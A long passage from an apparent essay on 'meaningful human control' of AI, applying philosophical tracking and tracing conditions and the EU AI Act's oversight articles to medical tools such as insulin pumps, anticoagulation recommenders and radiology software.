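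Tracking is harder to establish than accuracy because it concerns cases that have not happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It classified new photos well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A scan-reading program might likewise score well in a trial by relying on a quirk of the hospital's equipment. To discover this, someone would have to test it on scans where the quirk appears without the disease, or the disease without the quirk.

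The reasons can belong to a designer or a legislator instead of the user, as long as they are human and relevant. They can also be bad reasons. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. So on this account, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

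### Tracing

The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

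The same person has to meet both requirements. Programmers might know a weapon's weaknesses but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody is well placed to prevent a disaster. Tracing is meant to ensure in advance that someone has both, as well as to help investigators afterwards.

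Users also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot cannot inspect every component of an aircraft and has to trust engineers and mechanics, so they, rather than the pilot, may be responsible for an accident. Designers must not make the user's checks unduly difficult. The AI Act's duty to supply understandable instructions serves a similar purpose.

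### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for an action. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to sleep well before work. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) place such reasons on a scale from near (proximal) to distant (distal). Near reasons are simple and close in time to the action, like the intention to brake. Distant reasons are broader and include plans and, further along the scale, social norms and laws.

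Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal accident in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car tracked the driver's near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It could not respond to his more distant reason, which was to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry. It also failed to recognise that he was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull over. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful control, and that better automation can sometimes provide more of it.

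An agentic system can take many small actions that each fit a near reason but together conflict with a distant one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense because the slot is full or the topic is minor, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. A person who reviewed the refusals one at a time might have approved them all. Baum and colleagues propose that the head set priorities, limits and conditions for handing back control in advance, then inspect the results and revise the instructions. They add that such instructions remain mere intentions unless some mechanism makes the system respond to them.

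### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot simply add responsiveness to moral reasons to a product specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties that a team can work on:

- The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
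- The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The domain is narrower than what the software can do. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's risk of death could inform decisions about both offering palliative care and rationing intensive care beds. A hospital might decide that staff ought to use it only for palliative care, even though the calculation is the same for both uses.

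Under the property about ability and authority, people's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. A doctor who has an override button but no time to think has more authority than ability. The hospital could give the doctor more time, or place more of the responsibility on whoever sets the pace of work.

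The links between human decisions and a system's outcomes have to work in both directions. People who make morally important decisions about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and anyone who investigates an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

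### Control without approval, and approval without control

These conditions imply that human approval of each output is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Both points are easy to miss because people ordinarily say that whoever presses the button is in control.

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it begins, much as Article 36 does. Roorda argues that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because ordering a commander to assess a weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law and its vulnerability to hacking does not give the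 commander the capacity to do so.

A person who approves a decision may still not control it. They may be able to influence only the less important part of the process, like the radiologist who sees only the scans that software sends on. They may also lack the information, options or psychological capacity they need to respond well in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations.

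Articles 14 and 26 require an override function and a trained overseer. Under this theory, both therefore matter, but they are not enough to show that a system is under control. The software and the organisation around it must also respond to the right reasons.

### Testing the conditions on an insulin pump

Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes is a useful test case. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. A system that adjusts the flow every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, many while the patient is asleep, and nobody approves most of them.

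The pump tracks the most important fact fairly well, because the dose rises and falls with the measured glucose. This works only while the sensor is accurate. If the patient sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can cause a falsely low reading, and the pump may withhold insulin the patient needs.

The patient's reasons are harder to track. Someone about to go for a run may want less insulin, since exercise often lowers glucose, but a glucose sensor cannot detect that plan. If the pump has an exercise setting and the patient knows when to use it, the whole system still responds to the plan, because the patient is part of the system. A patient who lives alone and fears a dangerous low at night may have good reason to prefer a higher glucose target than most people do. The pump can respond to that more distant reason only if its target is adjustable.

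An engineer at the manufacturer or the specialist who prescribes and configures the pump could satisfy the tracing condition. Even if both have completed all their training, the condition fails if the engineer knows about the false readings but considers dosing the clinic's responsibility, while the specialist accepts responsibility for dosing but believes the pump filters out such readings.

Suppose a cautious regulator made patients confirm every adjustment. Patients would have to wake throughout the night or receive their doses late, so the pump would track their glucose less well. A half-asleep patient who pressed "yes" would understand the pump no better than before. The extra approvals would therefore reduce meaningful control. A safe way to stop the pump is more useful because it lets the patient act on a reason the algorithm has missed.

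The example also shows a weakness in the 2018 account, which lets an engineer who has never met the patient satisfy the tracing condition alone, even if the specialist understands almost nothing about the pump. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are stricter, expecting moral understanding at least from those who make decisions with moral implications about a system's design, deployment or use. This would include the specialist who chooses the glucose target.

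### Whose reasons count

Tracking requires a system to respond to "relevant" reasons, and much of the difficulty is in deciding which reasons are relevant. An insurer may have a reason to shorten a hospital stay, while the patient has a reason to remain until a relative can help at home. Discharge-planning software could track either reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the theory and still disagree, on moral grounds, about whether a particular system satisfies it.

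Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show how much depends on which reasons a system is designed to track. They imagine a car that pulls over at the scene of an accident against its driver's wishes, because he has a duty to help the victims. Their point is that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons the system should track, and they don't argue that cars should behave this way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend an inclusive process for defining the system's domain. That is a reasonable answer for a general theory, but a hospital would still have to make most of the decisions itself.

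Baum and colleagues discuss a more technical objection from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. He argues that systems should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, rather than whatever happens to motivate the user. A doctor in a hurry may be motivated to skip an allergy check without a good reason to do so. But on some moral theories, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If relieving pain makes the world better, then the doctor, the engineer and the manager all have a reason to relieve it. Showing that a system tracks this reason therefore cannot show which of them controls the system or should answer for it.

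Baum and colleagues reply that roles tie reasons to particular people. For example, the head of a research group must keep unpublished work confidential as a member of an institution, and must make time for students as their supervisor. This reply suits medicine, where professional roles are well defined, but it limits the theory to cases where somebody holds such a role. Defenders of the theory could also drop the claim that tracking identifies who is responsible and leave that to tracing.

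### How much tracking is enough

No system responds to every relevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of responsiveness that depends on the system's purpose, so a service robot in health care should respond more to signs of distress than one in a commercial setting. They give no method for setting the threshold. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues deny that a yes-or-no check can establish whether an AI stays within its moral limits. Designers can use graded criteria to compare two products, but regulators have a harder time with them because they must eventually allow or refuse a product.

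*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the form of control should vary with the robot's level of autonomy and with whether it operates on soft or rigid anatomy. Anatomy matters because soft tissue moves when touched, which makes advance plans less reliable than they are for bone. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi, 2021) placed most commercial robots of the time at level 0, where the robot makes no decisions. A level 2 robot can perform a surgical task autonomously. Regulators could set stricter requirements for higher levels, but someone would still have to decide what each level requires.

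Researchers have also tried to measure meaningful control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how drivers behave in partly automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. Collecting both makes sense because drivers can feel in control even when the car has not detected a lorry ahead.

### Whether the phrase has one meaning

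"Meaningful human control" still covers different requirements. Article 36 requires a human action before each attack, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not. Omeljančiuk and colleagues require a clinician to judge whether an output suits the patient. An insulin pump that adjusts itself overnight would fail a medical version of Article 36's rule but could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 conditions. It would meet the clinical standard only if the specialist's earlier decision to prescribe and configure it counts as the necessary judgement.

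How control is defined can affect patients. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) describes possible tensions between preserving human control and benefiting the patient, particularly as microsurgery and emergency surgery create pressure for more autonomous robots. If control means that a surgeon directs each movement, it conflicts with the patient's benefit whenever a robot would do better unaided. Much of this conflict disappears if control means tracking, because a steadier robot may carry out the surgeon's aims more faithfully.

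In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that vague talk of a "human in the loop" helps companies make their systems look as good as possible. They also cite three problems Eggert has raised with meaningful human control, under the headings of compliance, dignity and responsibility, and they see all three in health care. The headings resemble the older objections to autonomous weapons: that robots cannot follow the laws of war, that machines should never decide over life and death, and that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. The 2018 theory helps most with responsibility. It does not guarantee compliance, since a commander can use a fully controlled weapon unlawfully. It also will not satisfy anyone who thinks delegating certain decisions to a machine is wrong in principle.

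UNIDIR proposed that people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" resolve its ambiguity by specifying what the control is over. For a scan-reading program, a hospital could mean control over each report, over the threshold at which the software flags a scan, or over the decision to use the software at all.

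## Meaningful human control applied to the individual patient

A clinician may also want control over what happens to one patient, which is narrower than control over a program's threshold or its adoption. Health ethicists took up the phrase "meaningful human control" before they had worked out what it would involve. Of the 42 records that Hille and colleagues reviewed, more than 80% dated from 2019 or later, and 28 gave the idea no more than a paragraph or two. Only eight mentioned tracking and tracing.

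The records did suggest a rough division of labour. The people they named as making control possible were usually designers, while those named as exercising it were usually clinicians (25 passages) and seldom patients (five). Almost none of the records named anyone who checks afterwards whether control existed. Hille and colleagues base their proposal on these three activities, which they call enabling, enacting and evaluating control. In a hospital that uses software to warn of sepsis, for example, the manufacturer and managers would give doctors the means to question a warning, a doctor would decide at the bedside, and someone else would check whether doctors really could have decided differently. The findings would go back to the manufacturer and managers.

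The review also explains why meaningful human control, an idea from the weapons debate, is hard to transfer to medicine. Individual preferences matter far more in medicine and can lead to different conclusions about what kind of control is needed. Medicine also has its own rules on decision-making and liability, which already give patients and clinicians some control. Hille and colleagues call the missing connection between the general concept and settings like medicine a "theoretical gap".

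### Starting from the purpose of medicine

Omeljančiuk and colleagues, four bioethicists at the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, try to fill this gap by starting from medicine instead of machines. They rely mainly on Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, and his co-author David Thomasma. Pellegrino thought medicine had an "internal morality", meaning that doctors' duties follow from medicine's purpose, the good of a sick person. Illness makes people dependent and threatens their freedom and sense of who they are. A doctor who offers help publicly promises to use medical knowledge for the sick person's good, a promise Pellegrino called the "act of profession".

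On his account, clinical judgement requires answering three questions in order: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help a great deal with the first two. The third takes phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to see the right course in a particular case when general rules do not settle it.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues considered two better-known approaches. They rejected principlism, which judges actions by a short list of principles such as respect for autonomy, partly because developers could build such a list into software that overruled the clinician's ethical judgement as well. This reason is more strategic than philosophical, since a theory can be open to misuse and still be right. They thought the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships, leaves unclear how a clinician takes responsibility for a particular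 patient.

From Pellegrino they derive three responsibilities that they think only a human can bear:

- Epistemic responsibility concerns how a clinician applies knowledge to an individual. Software can predict an event accurately without justifying why anyone should act on the prediction for this patient.
- Relational responsibility means responding to the patient as a suffering person. Here they draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom meeting someone who suffers creates an obligation to help. Software can process signs of distress, but it cannot be under that obligation.
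- Practical responsibility, which they call "phronetic", means acting rightly in the particular case. It includes recognising when to suspend a standard protocol to protect a patient's dignity.

They argue that AI cannot bear these responsibilities because it lacks consciousness and moral sensitivity, and that more data would not change this. Philosophers disagree about what machines could ever be conscious of, but the clinical conclusion probably does not depend on the answer, because software has made no promise to the patient and nobody can hold it to one.

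### The five requirements

Good judgement is a virtue that clinicians have to develop themselves. Meaningful human control, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues use the term, is the institutional condition that lets them exercise it. They divide it into five requirements, each of which protects something different:

- Primacy of clinical judgement protects the decision. A risk score counts as evidence, and the clinician may set it aside if it conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or the clinician's own professional assessment.
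- The prohibition of forced automation protects the room to deliberate. Departing from an output should be as easy as accepting it, so the workflow should not demand a justification only from those who disagree.
- Traceability and explainability protect the clinician's ability to see where an output does not fit. The clinician should know what a tool assumes and, where possible, how confident the model is.
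- Transparency towards patients protects their part in the decision. Patients should know that AI contributed, what its limits are and which alternatives they have.
- Clinical authority over tools protects the choice of methods. The hospital decides which tools to make available, and the clinician decides which of them to use in a given case.

Hospitals, professional societies and licensing authorities would share the work of implementing these requirements. Where a requirement conflicts with an institutional or technical demand, such as an efficiency target, Omeljančiuk and colleagues apply a single test, which is whether the clinician can still act as a moral agent towards the individual patient. If the clinician cannot, the requirement takes priority over the other demand.

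Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish between whether a system is safe to operate, which is the AI Act's concern, and whether using it is appropriate for a particular patient, which the clinician judges. They describe the clinician as a "moral interpreter" who interprets a general output in light of one person's life.

### An 84-year-old with atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants reduce the risk of clots but increase the risk of bleeding. Suppose an 84-year-old woman has the condition, has fallen twice in the past year, and tells her doctor that she fears bleeding more than a stroke. A validated AI tool recommends an anticoagulant.

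The tool is right under current guidelines. *Anticoagulation in Frail Older Adults with Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation* (Fabbri, Maestri and Muratori, 2025) explains that the score recommended by the European Society of Cardiology gives two points to anyone aged 75 or over, which is enough to support treatment. Neither old age nor frailty is a contraindication in itself.

Her falls also count against treatment less than many people assume. *Thromboembolism in Older Adults* (2021) cites a modelling study of older patients with atrial fibrillation and one further risk factor for stroke. The study estimated that they would have to fall 295 times a year before the added risk of a subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and the skull, outweighed the protection against stroke. Falls are still dangerous, however. According to *Anticoagulant use in older persons at risk for falls* (2023),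 half of people over 80 fall at least once a year, and 5–10% of falls cause serious injury.

Suppose that Article 14 applies to the tool and everyone has complied with it. The doctor can find out how well the tool performs in frail patients. She knows that people tend to rely too much on such tools, and whether the number on the screen is a risk of stroke or an estimate of overall benefit. She can reject the recommendation, and the hospital has given her the training and authority to do so. If the software had counted an earlier stroke that never happened, all of this would help her notice.

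The software has made no mistake, but the doctor still does not know what to prescribe. She first needs to find out what the patient is afraid of. The patient may believe that any fall while taking the medicine would kill her, in which case the evidence on falls could change her mind. Or she may have watched her husband die of a brain haemorrhage, understand the figures, and still prefer the risk of going without the medicine.

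That preference would put her in a minority. *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation, Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment* (2018), an international survey, found that patients generally care more about avoiding a stroke than avoiding bleeding. But the kind of bleeding matters, and a strong fear of fatal bleeding is not eccentric. In an experiment described in *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* (2025), adults with a history of cardiovascular disease would accept a 2.8% risk of stroke in return for a 1% lower risk of dying from a bleed.

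A simple calculation shows why an accurate prediction cannot settle the matter. Let *S* be the number of strokes that treatment prevents, *B* the number of serious bleeds it causes, and *w* how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a stroke:

net benefit = *S* − *w* × *B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating 1,000 patients like her for a year prevents 20 strokes and causes 8 serious bleeds. If she considers a bleed as bad as a stroke (*w* = 1), the net benefit is 12 and she should take the medicine. At *w* = 2.5 the net benefit is zero. At *w* = 3 it is −4, and she should not take the medicine, even though the stroke and bleed rates are the same. The tool can estimate both rates correctly without any information about her *w*.

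Her own weighting matters more when the average benefit is small. Fabbri and colleagues describe a Danish study of 36,223 frail patients in which anticoagulation had a net clinical benefit of 0.70%, and the benefit shrank with age and frailty. Such studies are not randomised, and doctors tend to prescribe anticoagulants to the healthier patients, so the true benefit may be smaller.

The doctor can also do more than accept or reject the recommendation. She could first reduce the risk of bleeding, for example by stopping an unnecessary aspirin or anti-inflammatory drug. She could suggest apixaban, which seems to be the safest of the newer anticoagulants for frail patients, and arrange to review the decision after three months. A reduced dose, chosen as a compromise between the tool's recommendation and the patient's wishes, could leave the patient with a risk of bleeding and too little protection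 against stroke. Almost one in four older adults on these medicines receives an inappropriately low dose.

If the patient understands all this and still declines, the doctor should disregard the AI's output even though it is correct. A hospital that counted every departure from a correct recommendation as an error would count this one too, although on Omeljančiuk and colleagues' account, human control exists to allow such decisions.

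### Testing the contrast against the law

The case supports the distinction between safety and appropriateness, but it does not show that the AI Act is only about safety. Article 14(4)(d) lets the overseer disregard an output "in any particular situation", without limiting the reasons. The doctor can disregard the output whether the software misread the record or her patient is afraid of bleeding. This part of Article 14 therefore applies within the clinical encounter.

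Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that the Act leaves open what an override should preserve. Article 14(2) gives a partial answer, since human oversight must aim to minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free and informed consent in medicine, so a doctor who sets aside a recommendation because her patient refuses the treatment arguably serves that aim. But Article 14 does not require her to ask the patient anything. If she had prescribed the anticoagulant without mentioning the risk of bleeding, she might have broken national medical law, but neither the provider nor the hospital would have breached Article 14.

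Their second criticism is that the Act treats oversight mainly as a design feature of a product, while the clinic may penalise a doctor for using it, since an override can take time and require extra tests. The hospital's duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to give overseers authority and support weakens this criticism, because it is hard to reconcile with punishing justified overrides. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite the provision but give it little weight in the comparison. Article 26(3) adds that these duties do not affect the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law. Medical law therefore continues to apply alongside the AI Act, so legislators did not need to define good care in it.

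The table compares their description of the Act with its text.

| Requirement | How Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe the Act | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | Does not require it | Allows the overseer to disregard any output, without saying when they should |
| No forced automation | Requires awareness of over-reliance, which is not protection | Also requires authority and support, but has no rule on defaults or penalties for disagreeing |
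| Traceability and explainability | Treats them as tools of governance | Also requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly |
| Transparency towards patients | Requires procedural disclosure | For most AI medical devices, gives patients no right to know |
| Clinical authority over tools | Does not address it | Allows the overseer to decide not to use the system in a particular situation |

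In most rows of their comparison, the Act offers somewhat more than they credit it with. They also describe clinicians under the Act as generally following AI-supported protocols unless there is a contraindication. Article 14 contains no such rule, though this may be a fair prediction of how a busy hospital would comply.

They are too generous on transparency. They cite Articles 13 and 52 (now Article 50) for duties of disclosure, but neither would entitle the woman in the example to learn that software had contributed to the recommendation. Other law may not help her either, since *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) finds it unclear whether patients' general right to information obliges health professionals to disclose each use of AI. A hospital that adopted the clinical standard would therefore have to tell many patients that software had contributed to a recommendation,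 even though the AI Act does not require it to.

The Act allows clinicians to judge whether an output suits the patient, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues require them to.

### Whether control needs a clinician in the encounter

As the insulin pump example showed, the philosophical theory does not require a clinician to judge each case. If the anticoagulation tool included a question about how the woman weighs bleeding against stroke, used her answer in its calculation and recommended no treatment, it would respond to her reason better than a doctor who never asked.

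Omeljančiuk and colleagues take the term "meaningful human control" from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but they take the requirement for a clinician from Pellegrino. They argue that no system can fill the role of interpreter, because that role is defined by a moral relationship with the patient. This makes the claim true by definition, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that every medical decision needs such a relationship.

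A more practical argument for the doctor is that a questionnaire records the patient's answer, while a doctor may notice that the answer rests on a misunderstanding, or that a daughter is answering for her mother. This is a claim about who does the job better, which researchers could test. Conversational software might also learn to probe an answer, and if it did so as well as a doctor, only the moral argument would remain.

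### What professional duties already cover

A sceptic could say that none of this is about AI. The doctor would owe her patient the same conversation if the recommendation came from a printed chart, and the guideline score is simple enough to add up by hand. Patients also already have the legal right to refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of advice from AI, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), a study of AI in a clinical pathway in Britain's National Health Service.

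Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that AI differs from older aids in its scale, its opacity and the authority it gets from statistics and institutions, so it can replace a doctor's deliberation instead of informing it. The argument from opacity is weak in this example, because anyone can check the score. The arguments from scale and authority are more convincing. If the hospital shows every doctor the same recommendation and then audits how many followed it, disagreeing with it becomes harder than ignoring a chart on the wall.

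Their distinction between virtue and its conditions is a better reply. Professional duties bind the doctor but do little to stop a hospital from making those duties hard to fulfil. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want institutions to protect clinicians from audit pressure, penalties and workflow constraints when they depart from an AI output for good reasons.

Tambone and colleagues reach a similar point through medical law. They propose the term "professional exigibility" for what one can reasonably demand of a particular professional in the actual circumstances. In their example, two clinicians have the same validated tool. One has training, information and support, while the other has only nominal access to the tool, so one might reasonably expect less of the second under the law. The example shows that professional duties depend partly on what the hospital has arranged, though this does not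 automatically excuse the second clinician.

The sceptic is therefore mostly right that the primacy of clinical judgement adds little, since good doctors and consent law already recognise it. The prohibition of forced automation adds more because it applies to hospitals.

### When the tool is more accurate

If clinicians are less accurate than the software, giving priority to their judgement could harm patients. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept part of this. They consider it a failure of professional responsibility to decline, without justification, a tool that evidence shows reduces errors. But they think accuracy creates a duty to consult the tool, not to defer to it. They add that deferring does not remove human weaknesses, because tired or biased doctors may also rely too much on an opaque output.

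This answer works when the doctor departs from the tool because of the patient's values, but less well when the disagreement is about facts. According to Fabbri and colleagues, worries about bleeding lead clinicians to undertreat frail patients even when there is no clear contraindication. A doctor who withheld the anticoagulant simply because "she falls" would probably be making the mistake the tool could have prevented. Yet the first requirement protects that override too, because it covers conflicts with the clinician's professional assessment.

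The doctor has good reason to replace the tool's assumption about *w* with the patient's own view. She needs much stronger grounds to replace its estimates of *S* and *B*, such as a condition the software did not take into account. Omeljančiuk and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of override. Separating them would preserve most of what they want to protect and make ordinary errors harder to excuse.

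Doctors can also be wrong about *w*. The 2018 survey cites a Canadian study of 266 patients on anticoagulants, in which patients and physicians differed over which features of the treatment mattered. A doctor who guesses that a frail patient would rather avoid bleeding may be relying on her own fear instead of the patient's. The case for a human interpreter therefore depends on the interpreter asking patients what matters to them.

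### Who chooses the tools

The fifth requirement could bring the clinician into conflict with the patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of diagnostic or decision-support tools. They anticipate the objection that this is a claim to professional power, and reply that it covers only the use of available tools in a particular case and that the hospital still controls budgets. This reply addresses a hospital manager's concerns but not the objection of a patient who does not want AI involved in her care.

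*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) proposes that patients should be able to decline AI and receive reasonable care without it, where this is legally and clinically feasible. Many respondents in a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), also thought that patients with the capacity to decide should be able to reject AI, even if doing so is unwise. Some respondents doubted that patients would still have a real choice if human readers lost their skills or were no longer available.

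Current law gives clinicians considerable discretion here. According to the NHS study, professionals normally decide which tests to run and how to process samples, and it is unclear whether a patient could refuse AI analysis of her tissue slides. The 2024 article on the GDPR reports that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to refuse automated medical decisions.

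Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, suggest a useful middle position for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They distinguish between a patient who wants to keep AI or an outside company away from her data and one who wants the hospital to maintain a separate service without AI. The first patient asks others not to do something, and her claim can be strong, especially if privacy is at stake or nobody has tested the model on people like her. The second asks for staff, time and equipment that other patients also need. They also compare AI with a trainee who takes part in an operation. The patient has an interest in knowing who or what contributes to her care, even if she cannot dictate every detail of how the team works.

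Their approach would be easy to apply to the anticoagulation case. If the woman objected to the software, her doctor could ask why, work out the guideline score by hand and have the same conversation about stroke and bleeding. Insisting on the tool would gain almost nothing. Accommodating her would be harder if she needed a scan at a hospital where software sorts every image before a radiologist sees it.

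The fifth requirement is also in tension with the fourth. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want patients to know about AI so that they can ask questions and express preferences, but the clinician would not have to follow a preference against using the tool. Their test for resolving conflicts does not help, because it protects the clinician's moral agency and they designed it for pressure from institutions and technology. If the purpose of medicine is the patient's good, as Pellegrino held, clinicians should at least have to give a reason for using a tool that a patient has asked them to avoid.

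## Points in care at which a human can intervene

A clinician can ask whether an output suits her patient only if it reaches her while she can still act on it. By then, other people have usually made choices that affect what she sees and what she can change. Hille and colleagues distinguish between enabling, enacting and evaluating control, which roughly match what people do before an output exists, while someone uses it, and afterwards.

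### From installation to follow-up

People can first influence the output of software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays when the hospital chooses a product, and when the manufacturer or the hospital sets the threshold above which it marks a scan. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A low threshold might mark 19 of them, along with 196 healthy people. A higher one might mark 16 of them and only 49 healthy people. Raising the threshold would spare 147 people a false alarm but leave three more cancers unmarked. A radiologist could still find those three without the software's help.

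The hospital then routes cases by deciding which scans go through the software, which go to the top of the queue and which need a human reader. The radiographer who takes the image can often correct a routing mistake, because she knows whether the patient moved or is too young for software designed for adults.

The hospital also decides whether the radiologist reads the scan before the AI's marks appear. If she does, she can compare the marks with her own opinion. She then reviews each mark, accepts or rejects it, and writes a report.

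Next, the doctor who ordered the X-ray discusses the result with the patient. Of everyone involved, she probably knows the patient best, but she probably also knows the least about the software, since the report may not mention it. She can order another test, ask for a second reading, or agree with the patient not to investigate a small shadow further.

In a later audit, the hospital can compare the software's outputs with biopsies and eventual diagnoses, then change the threshold or withdraw the product. An audit mostly helps future patients, although the hospital can call back a patient whose tumour was missed. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations between therapy sessions, warns that occasional review by clinicians is likely to miss important failures, while reviewing every message would exhaust the reviewers. It recommends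 checking whether reviewers' findings change the system's thresholds and responses.

### Gates and switches

People often call these positions "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces one by default but they can prevent, change or override it.

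An older scale of automation distinguishes approval from veto. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. If the human is away from the desk, nothing happens at level 5, but the computer goes ahead at level 6.

A compulsory signature is therefore a gate, even if the person signs carelessly. A person who monitors an automatic process and rightly doesn't intervene does not cause the output, but their presence still matters because they would have stopped a bad one.

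Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which someone on the loop can act:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before an individual output takes effect.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews outputs afterwards and changes how the system behaves in future.
- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits in advance, inspects the results and revises the limits. If nobody can revisit a limit, setting it was ordinary design.

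Only synchronous intervention can change the decision now in front of the overseer. Control over thresholds and audits is control over the process.

Points of intervention also differ in how independent the person's judgement is of the software. A radiologist who compares the software's marks on a mammogram with her own reading could have formed her view without them. A clinician who has worked with an intensive care warning system for years may have learned to judge danger by the same signs the software uses, even when she overrides it. She would then be less likely to notice the dangers it misses.

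### Whether Article 14 describes a switch

Baum and Laux argue that the human oversight required by Article 14 is a form of being on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. The overseer need not take part in every decision. Having to click "approve" on every output puts a doctor in the loop but does not by itself make her an overseer. Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording concerns only whether a human took part, although data protection authorities read it more strictly.

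Article 14(4) mostly supports them. Monitoring a system, reversing its output and stopping it are ways to correct something that would otherwise continue. The first four paragraphs of Article 14 don't require a person to approve an output before it takes effect.

Baum and Laux's reading fits paragraph 4 but is too broad for the Article as a whole, because paragraph 5 bars action on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it.

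Decision support is harder to classify. The anticoagulation tool produces its recommendation whether or not the doctor looks at it, so she is on the loop for the recommendation. But the patient gets no medicine unless she prescribes it, so she is in the loop for the treatment. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on the process being described, and that one person can hold both roles. An override button adds little for this doctor, because she can decline to prescribe. The parts of Article 14(4) about interpreting outputs and staying aware of automation bias are more useful to her.

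A doctor who holds both roles has a conflict, because she is part of the process she is supposed to check. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else in the organisation review patterns across many cases, and designing software to show where the doctor's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A small practice may have nobody else to do the review.

Their claim is best understood as describing the legal minimum for clinical AI. Article 14 lets a high-risk medical system run without anyone approving each output, but it does not stop a provider or hospital from requiring that approval.

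### A radiologist reading with AI

In the most familiar arrangement, the software analyses the X-ray first. The radiologist then opens the image with the software's marks on it, the referral note and, if the hospital's systems are linked, the patient's earlier scans and history. The referring doctor receives the report only after she has written and signed it.

An approval step can still favour acceptance. In image analysis, the forced automation that Omeljančiuk and colleagues oppose can be as simple as software that automatically opens the next scan once the radiologist accepts a finding.

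The radiologist and the referring doctor can each ask whether the AI's output suits the patient. The radiologist can judge whether a shadow the AI has marked matters given the patient's history, for example if it is a scar from old tuberculosis. She seldom meets the patient, however, so the referring doctor is the one who can ask whether a frail 90-year-old would want a biopsy.

### Prostate scans that no radiologist reads

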